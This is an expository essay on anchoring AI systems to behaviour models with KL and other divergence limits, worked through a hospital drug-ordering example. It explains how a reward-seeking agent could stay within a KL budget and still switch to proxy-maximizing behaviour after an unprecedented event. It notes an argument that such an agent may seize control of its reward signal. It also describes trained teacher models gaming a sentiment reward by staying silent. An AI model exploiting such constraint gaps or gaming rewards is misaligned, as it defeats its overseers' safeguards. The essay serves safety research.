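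This filter selected situations by difficulty rather than driver skill, so the experiment doesn't test expert-only data. It does compare imitation with telling the system directly what to avoid. When Lu and colleagues trained on the hardest tenth and also penalised near-collisions, failures in the hardest scenes fell to 2.59 per cent, less than half the rate of the simple imitator trained on the same data. Part of that gain may come from training in simulation, which the simple imitator didn't have.

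### How many clean records are enough

Suppose the hospital's reviewers check n independent orders and find no disasters. By the reasoning that Cloete and colleagues apply to a base policy, the highest disaster rate p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a sample of n records contains no unsafe behaviour, the statistical rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of unsafe behaviour is below about 3/n. The sample can't establish a tighter limit at that confidence level.

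Ten thousand clean orders are therefore consistent with a disaster rate as high as 3 in 10,000, three times the rate in the drug-ordering example. Clinicians who place order D once in 10,000 orders have a 37 per cent chance of producing 10,000 clean orders. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise a rate of 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. At 1,000 points of harm per disaster, that is an average of 3 points per order from disasters alone, compared with the clinicians' average of 0.15 from all causes.

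A sample that contains a disaster still gives an upper limit on the disaster rate, but a higher one. One disaster in n orders gives a limit of about 4.7/n, and three give about 7.8/n. This is why Waymo can draw conclusions about serious injuries. Three crashes are compatible with an expected number of up to about 8, far below the 58 that human drivers would have had.

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars have covered almost exactly that distance. Showing that the rate is below 0.11 would take 2.7 billion miles without a death.

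The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every disaster. If they miss half, the limit doubles, and after 10,000 apparently clean orders the true rate could still be as high as 6 disasters in 10,000. The hospital must also count disasters before it filters the data, because once someone has deleted the disastrous orders, their absence is no evidence about how often clinicians place them.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 10,000 orders came from only ten clinicians, and most disasters come from the occasional clinician who has misunderstood a drug. The hospital has then sampled only ten people, and ten clean records are compatible with about a quarter of all clinicians having the same misunderstanding. Another 10,000 orders from the same ten people would hardly lower that figure, but orders from more clinicians would, especially clinicians at other hospitals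 who trained under different teachers.

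## Whether a learned model stands in for people

Even if the hospital could show that its clinicians almost never place the disastrous order D, anchored training would compare the system with a behaviour model rather than with the clinicians themselves. We have so far assumed that this model matches the clinicians perfectly. A real behaviour model does not match them perfectly, so a system can be close to the model and still behave very differently from the clinicians.

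### Two small gaps that do not add up to a small one

Developers fit a behaviour model by minimising the average surprisal of what people did. With enough records, that average equals the entropy of people's behaviour, which training can't change, plus KL(people ‖ model), which good training makes small. Anchoring then limits KL(system ‖ model). But the safety argument depends on KL(system ‖ people), which neither step directly limits.

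If KL divergence worked like distance on a map, the first two would limit the third, because two towns that are each a mile from a third town are at most two miles apart. This rule is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. Cohen and colleagues prove this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with a single action that people never take. Suppose the model gives this action a probability of 0.01, and so does the system. Then

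KL(people ‖ model) = ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

KL(system ‖ model) = 0

KL(system ‖ people) = ∞

Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number shrinks the first figure as far as anyone likes, but the last one stays infinite.

KL(people ‖ model) averages over the things people do, so an action they never take has no weight in it. Giving that action some probability raises the divergence only by leaving less probability for the actions people do take. Training therefore penalizes a model heavily for ruling out something people do, but very little for allowing something they don't.

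In the drug-ordering example, suppose the model gives order D a probability of 0.01 instead of the clinicians' 0.0001, and underestimates the ordinary order A by the same amount. KL(people ‖ model) is then only 0.0095 nats. But a 0.1-quantilizer built on this model would choose D in one order in ten, compared with one in a thousand if it were built on the clinicians themselves. Expected harm would be 100.5 points per order instead of 1.5. Taylor's theorem still holds, but it limits expected harm to ten times the model's, not ten times the clinicians'.

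Designers can't simply anchor the system to the people instead. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that calculating KL(system ‖ expert) requires the expert's probabilities, which nobody has. Demonstrations are enough only for the opposite direction, KL(expert ‖ system), which has the blind spot just described.

In familiar situations, more records solve the problem. Each order provides an average of 0.0095 nats of evidence against the flawed model, so 1,000 orders would typically favour the correct one by about 13,000 to 1. The problem remains in situations with few or no records.

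### Where the records run out

A model can be overconfident in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied models of behaviour for simulated robots. These models predict an average action and a spread around it. With the usual neural networks, the predicted spread collapsed almost to zero away from the demonstrations, even though the networks had no data there.

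This makes the anchor far too strong. If the system and the model have the same spread σ and their average actions differ by one unit, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is half a nat when σ is 1 but 50 nats when σ is 0.1. The penalty then keeps the system close to a guess that no data supports, and Rudner and colleagues found that training became slow and unstable. They replaced the networks with Gaussian processes, a kind of model whose spread widens away from the data, and the robots learned much better.

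An overconfident model constrains the system to actions that nobody has shown to be safe. The repair avoids this but weakens the constraint. When σ is 10, the penalty for the same departure is only 0.005 nats, so a model with accurate uncertainty barely constrains the system. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns this weak constraint, and it applies even to an ideally careful predictor.

### Little constraint in novel situations

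The predictor in the theorem is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can run exactly. It assigns a weight to every program that could be producing the observed actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. Each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The history begins with actions by trusted people. The system then acts, and the predictor treats the system's actions as more evidence about the same source.

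K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and it is small when x is simple. An event is *unprecedented* if nothing earlier in the history fits its description. An example is the first order placed after a new drug comes into use.

According to Theorem 1, when an unprecedented event E occurs, there is a policy that earns almost the highest possible reward from then on while staying close to the predictor. More exactly, for any value v below the best achievable, some policy π has a value above v and satisfies

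KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ ln 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))

Here ξ is the predictor, U is the reward function, and h is the history so far. The constant d is the length of some general-purpose code, mainly a search procedure and Bayes' rule. The last term is the complexity of a single number, v times the probability that the predictor gave to the history, and a convenient choice of v can make it simpler. The divergence covers all the system's remaining actions, under whichever observations make it largest. (The paper prints Δ divided by log 2. In nats that is a looser limit than its proof supports.)

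The formula has no term for how safe the demonstrators are, or for how long the system will run. The proof explains why.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Build a second program that copies it until E happens and then switches to pursuing the reward.
2. The second program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Before E, both programs make identical predictions. No record can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights is the same when E arrives.
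4. Doing this for every program shows that at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's total weight is on "from now on, they will pursue the reward". Any sequence of actions that the reward-seeking policy might take therefore has at least 2^−Δ times the probability under the predictor that it has under that policy. The logarithm of this ratio can never exceed Δ ln 2, however long the sequence.

Suppose a new drug reaches the hospital. One hypothesis is that clinicians go on ordering as before. Another is that they do so only until the drug arrives, and then always place the order with the highest proxy score, which is D. Both hypotheses fit every past record. If the second takes 10 more bits to describe, it has about a thousandth of the first's weight.

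If a system now starts placing D, the first such order adds 6.8 nats to its penalty. That order greatly raises the predictor's probability for the second hypothesis, so the next D adds only 0.1 nats, and later ones add almost nothing. The total never exceeds 6.9 nats. Measured against the real clinicians, who place D once in 10,000 orders, a hundred D orders in a row would add 921 nats.

Ten bits is unrealistically few. If the switch took 1,000 bits, it could require up to 693 nats of KL divergence, and a limit of 20 nats over the system's whole life might well prevent it. So the theorem shows that a KL limit can help, but only if it is a tight lifetime limit, and developers more often set a penalty per nat. With a penalty of β per nat, a one-off divergence of 693 nats is worthwhile whenever it brings more than 693β in extra reward, and a long-running system has plenty of time to gain that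 much. Under a lifetime limit, the system can also imitate the predictor until E happens, which uses none of its allowance and leaves all of it for later.

The total is low only because the predictor treats the system's own earlier actions as if people had taken them. Language models do this, since they predict each word from everything already in the transcript. A behaviour model that used only data from the current patient would add 6.8 nats to the total for every D order. That is still less than the 9.2 nats implied by the real clinicians' behaviour, but it would not shrink as D orders were repeated.

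The theorem also doesn't show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues add that as a premise, arguing that near-maximal reward in the real world may require taking control of the reward signal away from people. The premise holds for the hospital's proxy, because a disaster scores highest on it, but it wouldn't hold for a reward that measured what the designers wanted.

### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

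The number of recorded human actions does not appear in the bound either. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are unprecedented. Once clinicians have dealt with a hundred new drugs, "a new drug has arrived" is no longer unprecedented, so the next switch takes longer to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as the history lengthens, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "this is order number T". Such an event is always unprecedented when it happens, and it is simple whenever T has a short description. However many orders have gone by, some later number, such as ten to the power of a million, has a very short description.

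This proof is less alarming than it sounds, because the next very simple number may be extremely far away. After a million orders, the system might wait for the ten-millionth, but it will never reach most of the numbers that make the growth so slow. The world also keeps producing other kinds of simple surprises, which is a stronger point in practice. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

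This doesn't undermine Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitation. A pure imitator samples from the predictor, so it would switch to reward-seeking about as rarely as the predictor's weight on that switch suggests, whereas an optimiser searches for it.

### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. A separate classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

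A fixed penalty per nat did not work. The teacher either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or learned nothing because the penalty was too high. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned little reward.

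These teachers mostly learned to say nothing, though a kind teacher might also have scored well. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies. Teachers with a budget of 20 nats switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. That change was too large for a budget of 10 nats, and teachers with that budget were silent only some of the time.

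The teachers used their divergence budget in the pattern the theorem describes. They used much of it in the first few turns, and once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved, yet silence remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

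They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 10-nat teacher | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model against 20-nat teacher | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

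These figures show that reward training made the teacher worse within a fairly small budget, but not that the gap between Mixtral and people caused this. Even if the budget were measured from a perfect model of people, 10 nats would let a system always do something that people do once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats would let it always do something they do once in 485 million.

The evidence for a gap between Mixtral and people is an estimate of what real teachers do. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the simulated teachers with 10 nats were further from people than from Mixtral. The estimate is reasonable for classrooms but less certain for text, because Mixtral learned from written transcripts, some of which may contain blank turns from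 damaged files or unfilled templates.

The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. In the theorem, the dangerous behaviour is simple because it is the best way to earn reward, and a short program can find it by searching. Silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure. No teacher in the experiment waited for an unprecedented event, and silence, though rude, is not catastrophic.

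Cohen and colleagues published the work at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. No replication appears to have been published, so the direct evidence still comes from six trained teachers, one reward and a reference model that is now far behind the best models. The mathematical result doesn't depend on these details of the experiment.

### Anchoring to a pessimistic imitator

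Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit, because they think other distances do worse, but changing the reference. Their new reference is the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues described in 2021, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model on its list assigns to it.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let μ be the demonstrators' true policy and ν the pessimistic reference. If μ is on the list, then ν(a) can never exceed μ(a), so dividing by ν(a) always gives a ratio at least as large as dividing by μ(a). Taking logarithms and averaging over the system's actions gives

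KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

Any system within 10 nats of the pessimistic reference is therefore within 10 nats of the people. If people would never take an action, the reference gives it a probability of zero, so a system with a finite budget can never take it either. The paper replaces the old rule, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

If the system's threshold α is low enough, both hypotheses about the clinicians are on its list when the new drug arrives. The switching hypothesis gives A, B and C a probability of zero, and the other gives D a probability of 0.0001. The lowest probabilities for the four orders add up to 0.0001, so the system has to hand nearly every order to a clinician. But as soon as a clinician places an ordinary order A, the switching hypothesis drops off the list, so safety here requires only one request for help.

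A real list would contain a great many such hypotheses, each predicting a different departure from habit, and the requests would add up. The 2021 paper proves that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add the results over infinitely many steps, the expected total is finite. A system can meet this bound and still ask about once in a hundred decisions after a million of them, with its total number of requests growing without limit. A hospital could employ enough staff to answer these requests, but a system that makes thousands of decisions a second could not wait for a person each time.

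The guarantee fails if the correct model drops off the list. To make that unlikely, designers must set α well below the correct model's starting weight, which nobody knows. A very low α is safe but leads to more requests. Setting it too high may remove the correct model, for example if clinicians would respond to the new drug in a way that takes a long program to describe.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might replace the list, much as consensus sampling relies on the lowest probabilities among a group of models. They are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the group would have to cover every important hypothesis. Networks trained on the same records may all make the same wrong guess about a new situation, and their agreement would then make the guess look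 well founded.

Even a perfect version of the repair would restore only closeness to people. Clinicians place D at a rate of one in 10,000, which corresponds to 9.2 nats, so a budget of 10 nats on a single order would still allow the system to place D every time. The repair works best for things that people never do.

A more recent proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the behaviour model. Its agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a reward of −L, a huge loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action as long as they know one that is safe.

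They prove that if an event has a simple enough description, the optimising part of the agent will not cause it unless a mentor has already done so. This addresses the simple surprises that defeat the ordinary anchor. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times.

However, learning from mentors takes a lot of their time. In the schedule that their theorem uses, the agent also hands control to a mentor at random, less often as time goes on but for longer periods. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, a mentor is still in charge roughly 70 per cent of the time after a million steps. The design also starts from AIXI, an ideal reasoner that no computer can run, so it is a different theoretical answer to the problem, not a test of the original one.

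### What language models stay close to

Cohen and colleagues' 2024 description of the leading language models as reward-seekers kept close to a predictor no longer fits the whole field. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, states that reinforcement learning for its largest model used no KL penalty, so that training got no safety benefit from anchoring.

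Where developers do use a penalty, the tuned model that often serves as the reference may have been trained on other models' output. In the experiments in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 755,844 responses that a larger model had rewritten. They then used a frozen copy of the result as the reference for preference training, so the system stayed close to a small model's imitation of a larger model's prose.

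Other recent work has similar layers. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) first tuned a model on a much larger model's answers, then began reinforcement learning from that checkpoint with a KL coefficient of 0.001. If that coefficient applies to whole answers, an extra point of reward for an answer multiplies the ideal policy's odds of giving it by e to the power of 1,000, so the penalty restrains the policy very little. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that stayed close, during supervised tuning, to a frozen copy of GLM-5.2, another developer's model.

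Even before any tuning, a model does not necessarily stand in for people. The larger *K2-Horizon* models were trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The developers did not check most of this synthetic material. They did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code, because they reasoned that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of useful tokens.

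They also wanted the synthetic text to widen the range of what the model might produce, by adding content that is scarce or absent in natural data. That is sensible preparation for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. But an anchor protects by giving low probability to what people don't do. A model trained on trillions of tokens of behaviour rarely found in human writing gives some of that behaviour a higher probability, so a system anchored to that model is penalised less for adopting it.

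A tuned reference can still be a good one, since developers may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests that some people would answer. But they can no longer argue that a system won't do something because people never do it. They have to establish how often the reference itself misbehaves, which is in one way easier than with people, because they can run it millions of times. About three million samples without misbehaviour would put the rate below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the kinds of situation that the testers included.

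## Which measure of distance protects

Even if the hospital's clinicians are safe and its behaviour model matches them perfectly, the designers still have to decide how to measure closeness. Taylor's proof uses a limit on how many times more likely any action can become, whereas developers more often use KL divergence, which is a much weaker constraint on rare disasters.

### Three limits on the same disaster

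The 0.1-quantilizer makes no order more than ten times as likely as the clinicians do. To compare the measures fairly, we can set the limit on each one just loose enough to allow every policy that stays within this tenfold cap, whatever the reference policy.

Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio over the system's own actions, minus 1:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) [π(a) / π₀(a)] − 1

If no ratio is above 10, the average can't be above 10 either, so the matching limit is 9. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so its matching limit is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

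Now let d be the clinicians' probability of placing the disastrous order D, which is 0.0001, and let p be the system's. The system adds least to either divergence if it takes the extra probability from the other three orders in proportion. Then

χ² = (p − d)² / [d(1 − d)]

KL = p ln(p/d) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − d)]

The ratio limit gives p = 10d = 0.001. Setting χ² to 9 gives p = d + 3√[d(1 − d)], which is about 0.03. The KL equation has no simple solution, but p = 0.318 gives 2.56 − 0.26 = 2.30, so this limit allows D about 32 per cent of the time.

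| Limit | Highest probability of D if clinicians place it once in 10,000 orders | Highest probability if they place it once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 10 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| KL divergence of ln 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The last column shows how much the rarity of a disaster helps under each measure. When D becomes a hundred times rarer among clinicians, the ratio limit allows a hundredth as many disasters and the chi-squared limit a tenth, but the KL limit still allows D in a fifth of all orders. People defend anchoring by saying that humans almost never do terrible things, but that rarity does little to tighten a KL limit.

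Tighter limits don't change the result much. The 0.1-quantilizer itself has a chi-squared divergence of 5.2 and a KL divergence of 1.04 nats. A chi-squared limit of 5.2 would still allow D in 2.3 per cent of orders, and a KL limit of 1.04 nats would allow it in 16 per cent.

A chi-squared limit also guarantees a bound on expected harm, but it requires more knowledge than Taylor's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy multiplied by √χ². The clinicians' harm per order has a standard deviation of about 10, so a limit of 9 allows expected harm to rise by at most 30 points. The designers need to know only the clinicians' average harm to use the ratio limit, but to use the chi-squared limit they must also know how widely harm varies, which depends almost entirely on the rare disasters for which they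 have the least data.

### Setting a price instead of a limit

Developers usually set a penalty, β, per nat of departure, and training determines how large the departure is. At β = 1, the ideal anchored policy assigns probabilities of 46 per cent to the ordinary order A, 49 per cent to the shortcut B, 3.6 per cent to the better plan C and 0.7 per cent to D. Expected harm is 7.8 points per order, about five times that of the 0.1-quantilizer.

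That result depends on D's proxy score being 10. If the proxy overrated D even more and scored it 20, D's weight in the formula would rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and D would make up 99 per cent of the system's orders. At a score of about 14.9, it would make up half. The quantilizer's behaviour wouldn't change, because it uses only the ranking of the orders, and D was already at the top.

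A chi-squared penalty responds to the score much more gently. If λ is the price of one unit of chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) [r(a) − c] / 2λ

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and any order scoring below c gets zero. The ratio to the reference policy now grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the table, λ is 0.163, which gives the same average proxy score as the KL penalty when D scores 10.

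| Method | Share of D if it scores 10 | Share of D if it scores 20 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5, then 1.5 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.16% | 0.46% | 2.1, then 5.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.7% | 99% | 7.8, then 994 |

A hard KL limit of ln 10 would have capped D at 32 per cent, whatever its score. So replacing a limit with a penalty removes protection when the proxy is most wrong.

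Carey makes a related point about methods that add an imitation score to a reward and then choose the single best action. When doses vary continuously, the clinicians have zero probability of choosing any one exact dose. If a system always orders one exact dose, the ratio of its probability to theirs is infinite, and its possible loss has no limit.

### Why total variation does worse

Total variation distance measures how much probability a system shifts from some actions to others. It does not depend on how rare each action was to begin with. Raising the probability of D from 0.0001 to 0.0101 counts the same as raising that of the shortcut from 0.05 to 0.06, although the first change makes D about a hundred times as common.

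The 0.1-quantilizer moves 0.54 of the probability away from order A, mostly to the shortcut. A system that maximised the proxy under a total variation limit of 0.54 would move the same amount away from A, but all of it to D. Expected harm would be about 540.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a total variation limit has this effect in general, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of trusted people. The best-scoring policy within the limit makes an action more likely than the reference policy does only if that action is optimal for the proxy. Designers who use the limit because they fear optimal behaviour therefore get a mixture of ordinary behaviour and the behaviour they fear.

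Total variation also allows actions that people never take, whereas a finite KL divergence, ratio or chi-squared divergence rules them out. This is Cohen and colleagues' main reason for preferring KL divergence, and it is a good one for outcomes that trusted people never cause. This reason doesn't apply to order D, which clinicians occasionally place.

A total variation limit is useful only when the harm has a known maximum. A limit of 0.01 allows expected harm to rise by at most a hundredth of the worst possible harm, or 10 points in the hospital's case.

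### When the reward has a heavy tail

The jump in D's score from 10 to 20 is a small example of a problem that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse in general form in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces very large errors.

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example. A quantity is *light-tailed* if that probability shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

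Their first theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a policy by choosing a high reward threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t. The average proxy reward then rises by roughly c or more, because the policy receives a reward of at least t about c/t of the time. The remaining question is how much this change increases the KL divergence.

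For c = 10, we can compare a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

Each row gains at least 10 points of average reward. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this gain falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. With the light tail, it stays at about 10 nats, because extreme rewards are so rare that making them more common always adds about as many nats of divergence as points of average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a light-tailed quantity can rise by only a finite amount under any finite KL limit, and that this amount shrinks to zero as the limit does.

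Together, these two theorems imply that if the error has a heavy tail and the true reward a light one, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence approaches zero. Its true reward then ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the result to language models, which generate text one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text.

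The formula for the ideal anchored policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising sum Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy, and that average is infinite for every value of β. No ideal policy exists, because for any policy there is another that does better.

The other measures work under much weaker assumptions about the reward. A ratio limit keeps a non-negative reward's average bounded if the average was already finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a chi-squared limit does the same if the reward's variance was finite, as it is for the tail of 1/t³ above. The policies in the table have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 10 million, so any ordinary chi-squared limit would rule them out.

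A ratio limit still doesn't ensure the system gains anything worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues also study a system that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the true reward of the chosen actions falls back to the reference policy's average, because nearly all the highest scores come from errors. So a quantilizer with a very small q would risk up to 1/q times the reference policy's harm for almost no benefit.

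### What the tested reward models looked like

Relaxing the KL penalty can be beneficial when the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove in their fourth theorem that, if the true reward also has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the ideal policy's true reward grow without limit. It therefore matters whether the errors of real reward models are light-tailed.

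They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The scores on Llama's text are more relevant, because no sensible reference policy writes random tokens.

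Random samples rarely contain extreme values, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that gave the highest-scoring one they found 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. If the reward had a heavy tail, a tiny divergence would have brought a large gain instead.

The finding is reassuring but limited. Both models are small and old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

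Kwa and colleagues say that independence, the more doubtful assumption, is probably false in practice. They construct a case where the error averages zero at every level of true quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. Because the errors vary more widely than true quality, the highest scores go to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates. The chosen answers are no more than one standard deviation better than average, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall during training even though reward models look light-tailed.

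The theorems also don't show that training would find the worst policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both reward and divergence grow, possibly with a real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit. A system at that limit can raise the proxy further by making its rare hacks more extreme, which adds almost no divergence, and it can offset that small increase by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

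Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. If the hospital capped scores at 10, D could never reach 20, and its share under the KL penalty would stay at 0.7 per cent. But a cap can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would receive the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### From single choices to courses of action

So far we have considered each order separately. Harm often comes from a series of actions that would each be fine alone, so a limit on each action may still permit a great deal of harm.

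Suppose clinicians check a patient's drip every hour and raise the rate at one check in ten, independently of what they did before. Five increases in a row would kill the patient, and the chance of this over five checks is one in 100,000. If a system may be up to ten times as likely as the clinicians to take any action at each check, it can raise the rate every time. The fatal sequence is then certain, which makes it 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as it was with the clinicians.

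MIRI warns in its summary of Taylor's work that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The problem arises when an action's harm depends on what the system did earlier. It doesn't arise if the harms of separate decisions simply add up. For example, if each of a thousand unrelated drug orders has at most ten times the clinicians' expected harm, the thousand together have at most ten times the clinicians' total expected harm.

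One remedy is to divide a single limit on the ratio among all the steps. To keep the whole sequence within a factor of 10, each of five checks is limited to a factor of 1.58. With 100 decisions, the limit for each falls to 1.023, and the system can do little except imitate.

Another remedy is to rank whole courses of action and sample from the best tenth. Carey's experiments did this with complete runs of a game. The original guarantee then covers the entire course, so at most one patient in 10,000 can receive the fatal sequence. But long courses tend to have similar average scores, so selecting among them improves the score less. Over 1,000 independent drug orders, choosing from the best tenth of complete sequences raises the average proxy score by about 0.04 points per order, compared with 1.53 for quantilizing each order separately.

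*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) takes an intermediate approach. It models the task as a finite set of states, with known probabilities of moving between them, and gives each state an unknown, non-negative penalty whose average under the reference policy is limited.

Under these assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case result maximises its reward minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the system visits a state and how often the reference policy does. The limit therefore applies to the occupancy measure, which is how often the system visits each state, and does not compound from step to step. If the state records the drip's current rate, a ratio of 10 means the system can keep patients at the fatal rate at most ten times as often as clinicians do, however many checks there are.

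The best policy can always depend only on the current state, though it may have to choose at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* proves that an algorithm can find this policy exactly in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm requires a model of how every action changes the state, which a hospital would not have. The designers must also include everything relevant in the state. If they left out the drip's rate, the fatal sequence would again go undetected.

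### How small changes accumulate

KL divergence adds up over a sequence of actions instead of multiplying. But developers often look at its average per step, which can be tiny even when the outcome is very different. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any limit on single actions can fail in this way.

Their proof uses a small invented world, but its main idea also applies in a hospital. Suppose a patient needs a protective drug, and each hour a clinician has a 1 per cent chance of stopping it for good. A system in the clinician's place has a 2 per cent chance. While the patient is on the drug, this difference adds only 0.004 nats per hour. Over 100 hours, however, the chance that the patient loses the drug rises from 63 to 87 per cent, and the share of hours without it from 37 to 57 per cent.

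Making the hourly chances smaller and the stay longer shrinks the average divergence towards zero and leaves the outcome nearly the same. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the same approach works for any penalty that averages a distance over steps, if the distance belongs to a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared divergence. For any such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised proxy but lower on the true reward.

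Their result is more a reason to distrust averages than KL divergence itself. In the hospital example, the total divergence over the whole stay is about 0.17 nats and does not vanish as the stay gets longer. Limiting the lifetime total, as Cohen and colleagues advise, therefore avoids this failure, although a KL total still has the weakness with rare disasters.

Limiting the difference in occupancy measure avoids the failure more directly, because it compares how much time patients spend without the drug under each policy. In the glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a policy that gave patients slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step left their blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

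For chatbots that give one reply to one prompt, limits on actions and on occupancy are the same, because the reply is the whole course of action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two limits to differ once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools, as they now do.

### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem combines occupancy measures with chi-squared divergence. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. If each gain is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

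true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ

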